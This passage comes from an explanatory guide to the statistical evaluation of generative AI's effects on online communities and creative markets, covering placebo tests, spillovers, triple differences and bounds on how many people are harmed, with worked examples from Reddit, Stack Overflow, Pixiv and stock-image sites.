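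The size limit normally applies in both directions, so the relevant drift for Reddit is 0.133, not 0.093. The researcher then reports the *breakdown value*, the largest *M* at which the conclusion still holds. Treating each placebo estimate as one earlier drift gives rough breakdown values for Reddit. The claim that posts did not fall by 8.3 percent holds up to an *M* of about 0.4 (0.052 divided by 0.133). The corresponding values are about 0.9 for a 14 percent fall and 1.9 for a 25 percent fall. The exact values would differ because Rambachan and Roth's method allows for chance more precisely than adding the drift to the interval.

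Reddit's informational communities are therefore unlikely to have had a large loss like Stack Overflow's in the first six months. A loss of a few percent is quite possible, and so is a gain. Before seeing the data, Ibrahim and Zaki calculated that their design could reliably detect only falls of about 14 percent or more.

### A procedure for checking a comparison group

Researchers can apply the same checks to most before-and-after studies of AI for which several years of earlier data exist:

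1. Choose the comparison group before looking at the results, and write down why AI should hardly affect it. Prefer communities on the same site over the same months.
2. Run the full analysis at every earlier date for which the data allow it, with the same calendar months and the same length of time before and after.
3. Look at the average of these placebo estimates. If it is far from zero, as it was for the curiosity communities, the groups were already drifting apart, and the launch estimate needs a correction or a better comparison group.
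4. Look at the range as well. Subtract the largest upward placebo estimate from the lower end of the confidence interval, and the largest downward one from the upper end.
5. Calculate how much drift it would take to reverse the conclusion, and compare it with the drift at the placebo dates.
6. Check whether AI has changed what the data count, for example by writing some of the posts.
7. Search for other events around the launch, such as a protest, a new fee or a licensing deal. Placebo dates show only the kinds of drift that happened before.

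The fourth and fifth steps would compare Stack Overflow with the mathematics forums at dates before 2022. The pandemic would be a useful test, because questions on Stack Overflow rose in 2020 after years of decline. The researchers left that period out of their main analysis because of the disruption, but a placebo date in 2020 would show how far apart the two kinds of site can move in an unusual year. If the largest gap were around 0.05 log points, the 25 percent estimate would be secure, but if it were around 0.25, most of the estimate could be drift between the sites.

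## Spillovers in markets for images and art

Placebo dates can show whether two groups were already drifting apart before an AI system arrived, but not whether the system later changed the comparison group too, because it had no effects to spread before its launch. Economists call an effect on the comparison group a *spillover*, and statisticians call it *interference*. Difference-in-differences assumes no spillovers, so that each group's outcome depends only on its own exposure. Markets tend to break this assumption because buyers, viewers and artists move between parts of a market.

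### How a spillover distorts an estimate

Suppose a picture site starts to accept AI-made pictures of plain objects, such as a coffee cup. It still bans AI-made pictures of branded objects, such as a Starbucks cup, and AI-made medical scans, which have their own sellers and buyers. Before the change, people sell 100 human-made pictures a month in each category. The table shows two possible outcomes. In the first, some photographers who lose sales of plain objects start photographing branded ones. In the second, some buyers who would have bought a picture of a branded cup buy an AI-made picture of a plain one instead.

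| Human-made pictures sold | Before | Photographers move | Buyers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain objects (AI allowed) | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Branded objects (AI banned) | 100 | 110 | 85 |
| Medical scans (AI banned) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Effect on plain objects, compared with branded ones | | −30 | −5 |
| Effect on plain objects, compared with scans | | −20 | −20 |

The true effect on plain objects is a loss of 20 sales in both cases. Comparing them with branded objects overstates this loss when photographers move and understates it when buyers do. Comparing them with scans gives the correct loss but leaves out the change in sales of branded objects. Human sellers as a whole lose 10 sales in the first case and 35 in the second.

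*Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers* (Butts, 2021) describes a second bias, within the exposed group. If the site also accepts AI-made pictures of animals, some buyers of human-made pictures of plain objects may switch to those. The estimate for plain objects then combines the effects of AI in that category and in a neighbouring one. A site that plans to open only one category to AI images would need to separate the two effects.

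Spillovers can reverse the sign of an effect. *A Market Interpretation of Treatment Effects* (Minton and Mulligan, 2024) describes a market in which some suppliers become more productive and the extra output lowers the price for everyone. Suppose ten illustrators sell ten pictures each at $100, and the price falls to a quarter of its previous level whenever the number of pictures doubles. If one illustrator starts using AI and makes twenty pictures, the total rises to 110 and the price drops to about $83.

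| Monthly revenue per illustrator | Before | One uses AI | All ten use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first to use AI | $1,000 | $1,653 | $500 |
| Each of the others | $1,000 | $826 | $500 |

A researcher who compares the first illustrator with the others would report that AI raises revenue by about $826. The illustrator gains only $653, and the rest of the difference is the $174 that each of the others loses. If everyone uses AI, each illustrator loses $500. In a smaller trial, with one AI user among a thousand illustrators, the others would lose almost nothing and the comparison would show a gain of $998, but each illustrator would still lose $500 if everyone used AI.

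### A marketplace that banned AI images in some categories

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied one of the largest sites for stock images, which are ready-made pictures used by businesses and journalists. Buyers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images, and nearly all images cost the same. In December 2022 the site announced that it would accept AI-made images if sellers labelled them, and the policy took effect six months later. For legal reasons, the site did not allow AI-made images of real brands or AI-made news pictures. Goldberg and Lam collected 3.3 million images and divided them into 1,841 small markets by search term, such as "tennis ball", using the 395 markets for brand names as the comparison group.

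From the seventh month after the announcement, the number of active sellers in the other markets rose by 88 percent relative to the branded markets. New images rose by 119 percent and total sales by 48 percent. Goldberg and Lam report these increases as 78 and 39 percent because they read log points as percentages. They also report that the number of sellers who did not use AI fell by 23 percent. Sales of human-made images fell by about 32 percent.

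The estimated sizes of these effects depend on the method. The table converts the researchers' alternative estimates into percentages and adds a revision reported in the abstract of a talk by Goldberg, Ryan Institute's *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026).

| Estimate | All new images | Human-made images | Total sales | Sales of human-made images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | +119% | −20% | +48% | −32% |
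| Poisson regression | +141% | −15% | +46% | −41% |
| Comparison markets of similar size and sales | +57% | −30% | +26% | −38% |
| Sales spread over several months | | | +13% | −34% |
| Comparison markets with dissimilar images | +102% | −13% | +60% | −15% |
| 2026 revision | +136% | −15% | +82% | −28% |

Every method finds more images, more total sales and fewer human-made images. The growth in total sales is the least certain result, because the researchers could see whether an image had ever sold but not when. Their main method assumes that each image that sold did so in its first month. When they spread sales over the months after publication, the estimated growth falls to 13 percent.

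Human artists also reacted before the policy took effect. In the six months after the announcement, human-made uploads were already about 14 percent lower than in the branded markets. Few of the artists who left then could have lost sales to AI images, so the policy itself probably drove some of them away.

Goldberg and Lam measured variety with a model that turns each image into a list of numbers, giving similar images similar lists. New images resembled earlier ones slightly less than before. The paper's introduction reports a 28 to 35 percent rise in variety, but its main estimate is about 6 percent (0.005 on an average of 0.081). According to the 2026 abstract, AI-made images also cluster heavily in a few styles and subjects, which may limit their value.

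The researchers measured quality by training a second model on sales from before the policy to predict which images would sell. The average score rose by 0.45 points, from a baseline of 49.4 out of 100. Human-made images also improved a little, which the researchers think happened because weaker artists had left. These gains are small, and images score higher if they resemble earlier bestsellers, so a new style that buyers came to like might score badly.

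### Why total sales could have fallen

Goldberg and Lam also built a model of the market in which AI images can differ from human-made ones in cost and in appeal. Sellers enter if they expect to cover their costs. Buyers decide whether to visit the site, see one image at random, and buy it if they like it. The share of buyers who visit is

share who visit = average chance of liking an image + β × share of possible sellers who enter

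where β measures how much buyers value a large choice. Suppose β is 1, buyers like a quarter of human-made images, and 30 percent of possible sellers are on the site. The share who visit is 0.25 + 0.30, or 55 percent, and 1,000 possible buyers make about 138 purchases. Now suppose half of the images are AI-made and buyers like only one in eight of those, so the average chance falls to about 19 percent.

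If AI is only slightly cheaper and the share of sellers rises to 35 percent, the 1,000 buyers make about 101 purchases, and the site fills with images that people don't want. If AI is much cheaper and the share of sellers doubles to 60 percent, the larger selection draws more visitors, who make about 148 purchases. But a human-made image is 28 percent less likely to sell than before, because more images compete for each visitor.

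Goldberg and Lam conclude that the market on the site they studied grew and became more competitive. Total sales rose, but the chance that a new image sold fell by about 5 percentage points from an average of 34 percent. AI images there seemed to appeal to buyers at least as much as human-made ones, unlike in my invented numbers.

### Whether branded images are a fair comparison

Before the policy, buyers bought 82 percent of new branded images but only 24 percent of the others. The researchers found that the two groups had followed similar trends, but the gap suggests that they served different buyers, perhaps newspapers for one and advertisers for the other. A change in demand for news pictures could then affect only one group.

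Spillovers are also likely. Goldberg and Lam note that artists sell in several markets, so some who gave up on plain objects may have moved to branded ones, the comparison group. That would make the loss of human-made images look too large. Subscribers may also have downloaded fewer branded images, because each subscriber has a fixed number of downloads and some were used on AI images. That would make the growth in total sales look too large and the loss for human artists too small.

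To reduce these problems, the researchers repeated the analysis with more weight on branded markets whose images looked least like those in the market under study, since buyers are less likely to switch between very different images. The estimated fall in human-made uploads shrank from 20 to 13 percent, and the fall in their sales from 32 to 15 percent. We would expect both changes if displaced artists had moved into similar branded markets, but the check is not conclusive. The printed formula for the weights uses a score that measures similarity elsewhere in the paper, so it may have favoured the most similar markets instead. The sales columns also appear to have the wrong headings, and the 15 percent figure assumes that the columns are in the same order as in the main results.

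### Illustrators and comic artists on Pixiv

In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied Pixiv, the largest site for sharing art in the style of Japanese comics and animation. Viewing illustrations is free, and artists earn money by turning viewers into subscribers or clients. On October 3, 2022, Anlatan added an image generator to its writing service, NovelAI. By November, AI-made pictures were 22 percent of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4 percent of new comics, because the generator could not keep a character's hair or clothes the same from one panel to the next.

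The researchers therefore used comic artists as the comparison group for illustrators. They followed 674,668 illustrators and 59,887 comic artists who had posted before the launch, using data through March 2023. Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1 percent relative to comic artists', with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 to 15 percent. The most productive 1 percent of illustrators cut their uploads by about 15 percent, while the less productive half posted about 7 percent more. Fewer than 1 in 200 existing artists switched to posting mainly AI images. Most AI images came from newcomers, who posted about 15 pictures a month each, compared with fewer than two for an established illustrator.

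Viewers also paid less attention to human-made illustrations, with bookmarks per illustration falling by about 30 percent relative to comics. To see whether competition from AI was responsible, Kim and colleagues compared franchises such as Pokémon and *Naruto*, whose fans draw their characters. For each franchise, they divided the monthly number of AI illustrations after the launch by the monthly number of all illustrations before it. Where this ratio was 0.5 higher, bookmarks per post fell by about 45 percent more and uploads by about 7 percent more. The pattern for bookmarks is strong, but the one for uploads could be due to chance (p = 0.075).

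AI also affected comic artists. Some comics were AI-made, and illustrations made up more than 40 percent of the work of about a fifth of these artists. If the effect on uploads is proportional to the share of AI posts, the 10.1 percent estimate reflects a gap of 18 percentage points in that share, and the effect of the full 22 points would be about 12 percent.

Viewers moving from illustrations to comics would bias the estimates the other way. Illustrations received about seven times as many bookmarks as comics, so if viewers had shifted only 5 percent of their illustration bookmarks to comics, comics would have gained about a third. The comparison would then show illustrations losing almost 30 percent, which is close to the whole measured effect. The jump in comic bookmarks would have been easy to see, so researchers should always report how the comparison group changed.

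Kim and colleagues count artists as commercial if more than half of their posts link to a site where they sell their work. Uploads by commercial illustrators fell by 14.3 percent relative to commercial comic artists. But commercial comic artists had increased their uploads by about 12 percent relative to other comic artists, so commercial illustrators posted only about 4 percent less than those other comic artists. The increase among commercial comic artists may have had nothing to do with AI. Or paying fans may have moved from illustrations to comics, in which case the 14.3 percent includes the same move twice, as a loss for illustrators and as a gain for comic artists.

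Illustrators who had worked mainly on franchises with many AI images also began to draw characters from a wider range of franchises. Those who had relied on tags popular with AI users, such as descriptions of hair or clothing, used those tags less. Moving to less affected franchises would have increased competition there, so comparing franchises may understate the effect of AI.

### Commissioned art after a leaked model

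Three days after NovelAI's image generator appeared, hackers leaked the model behind it, and anyone with a suitable computer could run it for free. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, used the leak to study Mihuashi, a Chinese site where clients post a job with a price range and choose among the artists who apply. The leak was a sudden change because foreign image generators had been hard to use in China. The researchers compared weekly orders for full-length drawings of anime characters, which the model made well, with orders for wallpapers, which they thought it did not make well.

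They report that the average price fell by 64 percent, orders rose by 121 percent and revenue rose by 56 percent. These numbers can't all be right, because those changes in price and orders would cut revenue by a fifth (0.36 × 2.21 = 0.80). The mistake is again reading log points as percentages. The correct conversion gives a 47 percent fall in price, a 235 percent rise in orders and a 76 percent rise in revenue.

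Most of the growth came from personal orders, which clients may not use commercially. Adding many small, cheap jobs to a market can lower the average price even if no existing job becomes cheaper. For commercial orders, the price fell by about 9 percent and the number of orders rose by about 48 percent.

Artists who had registered before the leak completed 97 percent of the orders after it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing artists benefited and that newcomers using AI did not replace them. The data support the second claim better than the first, because they don't show which artists used AI or how the extra money was divided. A few fast workers could have earned most of it.

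The comparison is weak because it has only one exposed category and one comparison category. The usual formula for standard errors is unreliable with only two groups, so the reported values of around 10⁻¹⁵ wrongly imply near-perfect certainty. Anything else that changed demand for wallpapers that winter would count as an effect of AI. If wallpaper artists switched to the growing trade in characters, and clients then posted fewer wallpaper jobs, the estimated growth would be too large. The researchers rejected most other categories as comparisons because the leaked model had probably affected them too.

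### Books and artists' pay

New e-books on Amazon rose from about 120,000 a month in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) compared categories where releases grew quickly with those where they grew slowly, using the number of reader ratings to estimate how much people read each book. The average new book attracted fewer readers. In each category, the 100 most popular releases of a month were no more popular than before, but the next thousand were more popular.

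The two sets of categories compete for the same readers. Someone who spends an evening on a new romance may skip a thriller, so the slow-growing categories can lose readers to the fast-growing ones. The difference between them therefore doesn't measure how much readers gained overall. To estimate that gain, Reimers and Waldfogel used a model of demand in which people choose among books or choose not to read.

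Reimers and Waldfogel's estimate of readers' gain has fallen with each version of their paper. They first estimated that AI could eventually raise the value readers get from books by a quarter to a half. They later put the gain at 7 percent for 2025, and in the latest version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, they call it modest. Part of the fall is because the first estimate was for a future steady state and the second was for a single year. They also find in the latest version that books containing AI text made up more than half of the releases in 2025 and had fewer readers, while authors who were already active before chatbots still published as many books without AI as they used to.

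Studies of a single site miss the money artists earn elsewhere. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025) uses American data on pay and employment from 2017 to 2024 to compare artistic occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Through 2023, earnings in the more exposed occupations showed little sign of falling relative to the others. Employment grew more slowly in the more exposed occupations in 2023, but only in some versions of the analysis.

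This is weak evidence about illustrators, because the index measures exposure to chatbots rather than image generators. An illustrator could count as less exposed than a writer and still lose work to NovelAI. Average pay can also fail to reflect losses when people leave. If five artists earn $20,000 and five earn $60,000, the average is $40,000. If two of the lower-paid artists quit, it rises to $45,000, although nobody earns more.

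### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how each market works. On the stock-image site the price was fixed, so competition lowered each image's chance of selling. Pixiv viewers paid nothing but had limited time, so a newcomer's AI picture could take the place of an established artist's. On Mihuashi prices could fall, which let people who had never commissioned a drawing afford one. Clients there also wanted someone to revise the picture until it was right, so established artists could use AI to finish more jobs, whereas few established artists on Pixiv used it openly.

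The outcomes also differ. Revenue for character drawings can rise while many illustrators earn less, and uploads to Pixiv can fall while the people who used to upload there earn a living elsewhere. Compass Lexecon (2026) reports that on Lofter, a Chinese art-sharing site, artists who were active on several sites cut back more than others. Some of their activity may have moved to those other sites. If so, a comparison between Lofter and one of them would count the same activity twice, as a loss on Lofter and as a gain on the other site. Huang, Fu and Ghose studied how artists respond to platforms' AI policies, in research summarised by NYU Stern (2026).

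### Designs that reduce spillovers

A researcher can choose a comparison group that shares few buyers and sellers with the exposed one, like the medical scans in the first example, and treat nearby groups as a separate category. Butts proposes such methods for regions, where effects weaken with distance from a border. In an art market, distance could be measured by the share of artists who sell in both categories or of buyers who download from both. If the estimated effect changes steadily as the comparison groups get farther away, spillovers are a likely cause.

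When an AI system reaches markets at different times, it may affect some markets before they adopt it. Tagawa (2026) adapts the staggered methods from the Wikipedia section to this case, using an *exposure mapping*, a rule that turns other markets' adoption into a measure of how strongly each market is affected. The accuracy of the result depends on this rule. For Pixiv, a rule based on shared viewers and one based on shared artists could rank the same franchises differently.

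Distant groups can also help to estimate what would happen if everyone used AI. Minton and Mulligan show that the effect on those who use it is a weighted average of the market-wide effect and the simple comparison between users and non-users:

effect on users = *w* × market-wide effect + (1 − *w*) × simple comparison

In the example of the ten illustrators, the effect on the user is +$653 and the simple comparison gives +$826. With *w* at 0.13, the estimated market-wide effect is −$500, which is correct. To find the +$653, a researcher needs a group outside the market, because everyone inside it faces the lower price. It is also hard to know *w*. A researcher who guessed 0.10, because one illustrator in ten used AI, would have estimated a loss of about $910.

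Randomising whole markets, like the topics in the earlier Google example, avoids some of this guesswork. Fewer artists and buyers move between broad subject areas than between narrow ones, but a site has fewer broad areas to randomise. Distant comparison groups also have a drawback, because a group that AI hardly affects often differed from the market under study to begin with. The market for medical scans might be unaffected by AI pictures of coffee cups, for example, but still follow a different trend because hospitals changed their budgets.

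## Telling substitution from complementarity

Comparison with a group that AI never touched would still give only the net effect. Suppose AI Overviews bring one forum 30 new visitors a day and keep 20 regular visitors away, while they bring another forum 10 new visitors and keep nobody away. Both forums gain 10 visitors a day overall. A shorter summary might help the first forum, because it would answer fewer questions outright, but it would do little for the second.

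Substitution and complementarity sometimes show up in separate counts, as when Google News users opened more articles but fewer front pages. When one count mixes the two, researchers can compare groups by how well AI does their task, as the Wikipedia study did with articles that ChatGPT could and could not reproduce. They can also add a third difference to a difference-in-differences.

### People who like both products

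Survey data can make substitutes look like complements. Here are 200 invented people, half of whom love news.

| | News lovers | Everyone else | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a newspaper's website | 55 | 20 | 75 |
| Of these, also read the printed paper | 40 (73%) | 1 (5%) | 41 (55%) |
| Do not read the website | 45 | 80 | 125 |
| Of these, read the printed paper | 40 (89%) | 16 (20%) | 56 (45%) |

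Within each group, website readers are less likely than others to read the printed paper, even though they are more likely to overall, which makes the website seem to help the printed paper. If the website closed and its readers behaved like the others in their group, the printed paper's readership would rise from 97 to about 109.

Gentzkow (2007), in *Valuing New Goods in a Model with Complementarity*, dealt with this problem for the Washington Post and its website. In the working-paper version, *Valuing New Goods in a Model with Complementarities*, Gentzkow (2006) first estimated a model that ignored differences in readers' tastes. That model implied that the website added $10.5 million a year to the printed paper's profits. Once he allowed for those differences, he estimated that the website reduced the printed paper's readership by 27,000 a day, about 1.5 percent, and cost it $5.5 million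 a year.

His model gives each reader a value *u* for every combination of the two products. For products A and B, the key quantity is

Γ = (*u*(both) − *u*(B alone)) − (*u*(A alone) − *u*(neither))

Γ is the value A adds for someone who already has B, minus the value it adds for someone who has neither. In the two-product model, a positive Γ makes the products complements and a negative one makes them substitutes. A love of news raises the value of both products without changing Γ, but it still leads more people to read both.

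Gentzkow separated taste from Γ in two ways. First, some people had internet access at work or a fast connection at home, which made the website more attractive to them without changing the appeal of print. Second, he had data on what people had read in the past 24 hours and over the past five weekdays. Someone who treats the two products as complements tends to read both on some days and neither on others, whereas a news lover who treats them as substitutes reads both often, but on different days.

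The same mistake is easy to make with chatbots. A programmer with a difficult project may ask more questions on both ChatGPT and Stack Overflow than a colleague on holiday, even if every ChatGPT answer replaces a question the programmer would have posted on Stack Overflow.

### A third difference on Reddit

*The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, by Zhang, Cui and Zhang, compares 70,683 ordinary Reddit communities with 34,329 communities for adult material, rather than users of AI with non-users. Google lists both kinds in its regular search results, but AI Overviews do not cite the adult ones. After August 15, 2024, when Google extended AI Overviews to six more countries, ordinary communities gained 12.6 comments a day relative to adult ones, or 12.0 percent of their earlier average. The number of people commenting rose by 12.4 percent.

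The researchers found no detectable change in posts, but they mention this only in a footnote without figures, so a moderate change is possible. An increase in comments but not posts would make sense if summaries lead people to join existing discussions. However, most readers of a forum never write anything, so visits by people who only read could have fallen without affecting the comment count.

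To look for substitution, the researchers had a language model sort the communities by whether someone could get most of their value by reading posts alone. They call the communities that pass this test fact-based and the others experience-based. The *triple difference* compares the effect in the two types:

triple difference = (change in ordinary − change in adult, experience-based) − (change in ordinary − change in adult, fact-based)

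The table gives each group's change in daily comments relative to the change in adult fact-based communities, calculated from the regression.

| | Fact-based | Experience-based |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +7.7 | +16.8 |
| Adult | 0 | −0.7 |
| Difference | +7.7 | +17.6 |

The triple difference is 9.9 comments a day, with a standard error of 2.5. The researchers interpret it as a sign that summaries substitute for facts more easily than for conversation.

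Each entry in the bottom row includes any drift between ordinary and adult communities that would have happened anyway. Subtracting one entry from the other cancels this drift only if it is the same in both, a condition that *Conditional Triple Difference-in-Differences* (2025) traces to a 2022 paper by Olden and Møen. For example, the third difference would remove a drift of five comments a day relative to adult communities if all ordinary communities were gaining at that rate, but not if only discussion communities were. *Improving causal inference in interrupted time series analysis* (2026) warns that the estimate stays biased when the causes of the drift differ.

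Even a perfect triple difference estimates only the gap between the effects on fact-based and experience-based communities. If summaries attracted equally many new comments to both types and replaced none in the experience-based communities, they would have replaced about 10 a day in the fact-based ones. The data don't test either assumption. The "fact-based" category is also loose, since it includes image galleries and jokes, which a written summary cannot replace.

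Measuring these effects in comments per day is also a problem, because an identical percentage gain in both groups would produce the same gap if experience-based communities started with 2.3 times as many comments.

### What else differs between the communities

Before the launch, ordinary communities averaged 105 comments a day and adult ones averaged 32. The sorting classed 48 percent of ordinary communities as fact-based, compared with 74 percent of adult ones, mostly because people go to adult communities for pictures and videos. Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna (2025), in *Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators*, show that subtracting one difference-in-differences from another is generally wrong when researchers need to adjust for such characteristics.

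Reddit comments rose from 105.4 to 114.5 a day in ordinary communities and fell from 32.3 to 28.8 in adult communities. Comparing percentage changes instead of changes in the number of comments therefore raises the estimated gain from 12 to 22 percent, whereas the same switch shrank the Wikipedia estimate. Both Reddit estimates are positive.

AI Overviews may also have harmed the comparison group. The researchers typed the titles of 500 popular adult posts into Google, and 190 of them produced a summary, none of which cited an adult community. Someone who might have clicked through to an adult community could have read the summary instead. Any comments lost this way would count as a gain for ordinary communities, and the fall in adult communities makes up more than a quarter of the 12.6.

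*Three's a crowd* (2026) deals with this problem by adding a group that the change cannot affect and estimating the spillover separately. On Reddit, this group might be quarantined communities, which Google does not list. But Reddit quarantines communities for offensive or misleading content, so they would be a poor match for a gardening community.

Changes to Google's ordinary ranking are another possible cause. An update in March 2024 sent Reddit much more search traffic, and searchers who filter out explicit results would have seen only the ordinary communities. The researchers tested for a jump in the 30 days after the update and found none in comments, but a newly discovered community may keep growing for much longer. Under the size limit described in the section on Stack Overflow, the breakdown value is only 0.30 for comments and 0.50 for commenters, so a later drift about a third as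 large as the worst earlier one would make the gain in comments uncertain.

By November 2025 the gain was indistinguishable from zero, and the extra gain for experience-based communities had fallen from 9.5 comments a day to −0.2. The researchers attribute this to the worldwide launch of AI Mode in August 2025, which let people ask follow-up questions without leaving Google. The drop fits that date, but Americans had started to get AI Mode in May, and the gain held steady through July.

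### Bans on AI-written answers

People with questions can ask a chatbot instead of posting on a question-and-answer site, while people who answer questions there can use one to write faster. By April 2023, 18 communities on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, had banned AI-written answers. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 of them with 85 similar communities that had no ban.

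Weekly questions rose by about 14 percent (0.130 log points, which the paper reports as 13 percent), and answers per question did not change. The share of questions with an accepted answer within eight hours fell by 3.3 percentage points. Only about 17 percent of questions had such an answer, so this is a relative drop of about a fifth.

Part of this loss may come from the extra questions. If a community had 100 questions and 16.7 quick accepted answers, and the ban brought in 14 questions that nobody answered in time, the share would drop to 14.7 percent. That would account for 2 of the 3.3 points, even if people answered the original 100 as quickly as before.

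Both effects appeared only in communities outside science, technology and mathematics, such as those on languages or the arts. Questions there rose by 25 percent, and the share with a quick accepted answer fell by 6.7 percentage points. Using Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, which allows for bans on different dates, the researchers found no significant effect across all communities. Outside science and technology, however, they found that questions rose by 18 percent and the share with a quick accepted answer fell by 11.4 points.

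Ma and colleagues then compared communities by how well ChatGPT could answer their questions. Two people rated its answers to 1,612 questions from across the network. After a ban, questions rose in communities where ChatGPT answered badly, and quick accepted answers became rarer where it answered well. We would expect this pattern if poor AI answers drove askers away and good ones helped answerers. But there were only 15 bans, so each half of the comparison relies on a few communities.

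The size of the increase in questions is hard to explain. A detector flagged only 3.6 percent of answers as AI-written, and questions received about one answer each, so the bans could have removed only a few answers per 100 questions. Perhaps the announcement itself attracted people who wanted a human reply, or the detector missed many AI answers, or the estimate of the increase is too high.

Stack Overflow's own ban seems to have had the opposite result. *Unraveling the Impact* compared the site with a programming community on Reddit and found fewer questions, answers and first-time contributors after the ban. But Stack Overflow banned AI answers on December 5, 2022, five days after ChatGPT appeared. Posting fell substantially on Stack Overflow but not in Reddit's programming communities, so the comparison would show a fall even if the ban had no effect.

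Ma and colleagues report that Wang and Zheng (2024) also found that questions and answers fell, in data dominated by Stack Overflow, and suggested that fewer answers discouraged people from asking. The results overlap more than they seem to, because Ma and colleagues' own estimate for questions in science and technology communities has a confidence interval from a 9 percent fall to a 24 percent rise.

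We can't estimate the effect of ChatGPT's launch by reversing the sign of a ban's effect. A ban on AI answers removes them from only one site, as the poster site's ban left AI-made posters on sale at a rival. It can bring back askers whom AI-written answers had put off, but not those who now ask ChatGPT directly. A ban also signals what kind of place a community wants to be, which the launch did not. Moderators choose to impose bans, often because AI answers are already causing trouble.

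### Harder questions on a shrinking site

Programmers now ask longer and harder questions on Stack Overflow, which looks like complementarity, since chatbots could be freeing them to attempt more ambitious work. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025), by Helic and Santos, reports that the average question grew from about 39 to 43.5 lines in the six months after ChatGPT's release, but there was no such growth in the same months a year earlier. A program trained on graded coding exercises rated fewer questions as easy and more as medium, with no clear change in hard ones.

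The average question length can rise even if nobody writes longer questions. Suppose a site has 30 easy questions of 25 lines and 70 harder ones of 45 lines, so the average is 39 lines. If 24 of the easy questions move to ChatGPT, the average for the remaining 76 is about 43.4 lines.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used a language model to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python posted over three years. Basic questions fell from about 33 to 7 percent of the total, and advanced ones rose from 15 to 54 percent. Over the same period, questions about 30 programming languages fell to about 80 percent below their earlier trend. If Python followed that average, people posted about 20 questions for every 100 the trend predicted. About 11 of those 20 would have been advanced, compared with 15 of the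 predicted 100. The number of advanced questions would then have been more than a quarter below trend, even though their share more than tripled.

The advanced share would have needed to exceed 75 percent for the number of advanced questions to rise above the trend. Python probably lost more than the average language, since the researchers found larger falls in languages with more existing questions. The true loss of advanced questions may therefore be greater. Chatbots may still have helped some people reach harder problems, but if so, other people must have taken even more hard questions to the chatbots.

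The same effect can appear when researchers study types of user. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) examines people who had mainly asked questions on Stack Overflow before ChatGPT's release. Afterward, they posted fewer questions and, on average, more answers, and their answers came to resemble ChatGPT's. A reader might conclude that AI had turned askers into answerers.

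The 2,802 people who answered questions both before and after the release barely changed their average, from 2.77 answers to 2.75. Another 4,506, who had averaged 1.83 answers, stopped answering. Only 611 started, with an average of 2.36. Weighted by group size, the overall average rose from about 2.2 to 2.7 answers per person, while the number of people answering fell by more than half, from 7,308 to 3,413. Some of the newcomers may have started because of a chatbot, but most of the rise comes from less active answerers leaving.

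### Freelance work by type of skill

Demand for freelancers is a more direct measure, because researchers can sort job posts by skill. In *Winners and Losers of Generative AI*, Teutloff and colleagues (2025) divided the posts on a large freelancing site into 116 skill groups and had a language model label each group by whether AI could replace it, would complement it, or would leave it unaffected. After ChatGPT's release, demand for skills such as writing and translation fell by 20 to 50 percent relative to the earlier trend, most sharply for jobs lasting one to three weeks. Demand for machine learning programming grew by 24 percent, and demand for AI chatbot developers nearly tripled.

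The losses are good evidence of substitution, since they are largest for the short, self-contained jobs that a client could most easily give to a chatbot. The gains are harder to interpret, because a company may hire a developer to build a chatbot that replaces its freelance writers, in which case the developer's gain comes from the writers' loss. Jobs building chatbots are also mostly new work, which is closer to market expansion than to higher demand for an existing service.

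Demand for beginners fell even in the skills that AI was supposed to complement. The average job could therefore require more expertise simply because clients stop posting the easy ones, as with questions on Stack Overflow. Growth in the number of expert jobs above the earlier trend would be better evidence of complementarity than growth in their share.

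## How many people are harmed behind an average

In the first section's table of ten invented users, the summary had an average effect of zero, but it made four users visit the gardening site less often. The share of people an output makes worse off is called the *fraction harmed*. In ordinary cases, no experiment can measure it exactly, however many people take part.

In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) gives the example of a company that shows some users an old version of a page and others a new one. Half of each group clicks. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have stopped half the users from clicking and made the other half click. The data would look the same in both cases because each user saw only one version. A larger trial would measure the two click rates more precisely but could not tell these cases apart.

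### Bounds for a yes-or-no outcome

An experiment can still put bounds on the fraction of people harmed. Suppose a share *p*₀ of people do well without AI and a share *p*₁ do well with it. Let *a* be the share who do well either way.

| | Do well with AI | Do badly with AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do well without AI | *a* | *p*₀ − *a* (harmed) | *p*₀ |
| Do badly without AI | *p*₁ − *a* (helped) | 1 − *p*₀ − *p*₁ + *a* | 1 − *p*₀ |
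| Total | *p*₁ | 1 − *p*₁ | 1 |

The experiment supplies the totals but not *a*. No cell can be negative, so *a* is at most the smaller of *p*₀ and *p*₁, and at least *p*₀ + *p*₁ − 1 or zero, whichever is larger. Putting those two limits into *p*₀ − *a* gives the bounds:

max(0, *p*₀ − *p*₁) ≤ fraction harmed ≤ min(*p*₀, 1 − *p*₁)

Every value in this range fits the totals equally well. The share helped equals the share harmed plus (*p*₁ − *p*₀), so if one is larger, the other is larger by the same amount.

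### Clicks that summaries removed and created

For publishers, a search goes well if it leads to a click on an outside website. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, 46 percent of the searches that trigger a summary led to such a click when the extension hid the summary, and 28 percent did when Google showed it. The summary therefore removed a click in at least 46 − 28 = 18 percent of these searches and at most 46 percent, and it created a click in 0 to 28 percent.

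| Out of 100 searches | Fewest removed | Most removed |
|---|---|---|
| Click with or without the summary | 28 | 0 |
| Click only without the summary | 18 | 46 |
| Click only with the summary | 0 | 28 |
| No click either way | 54 | 26 |

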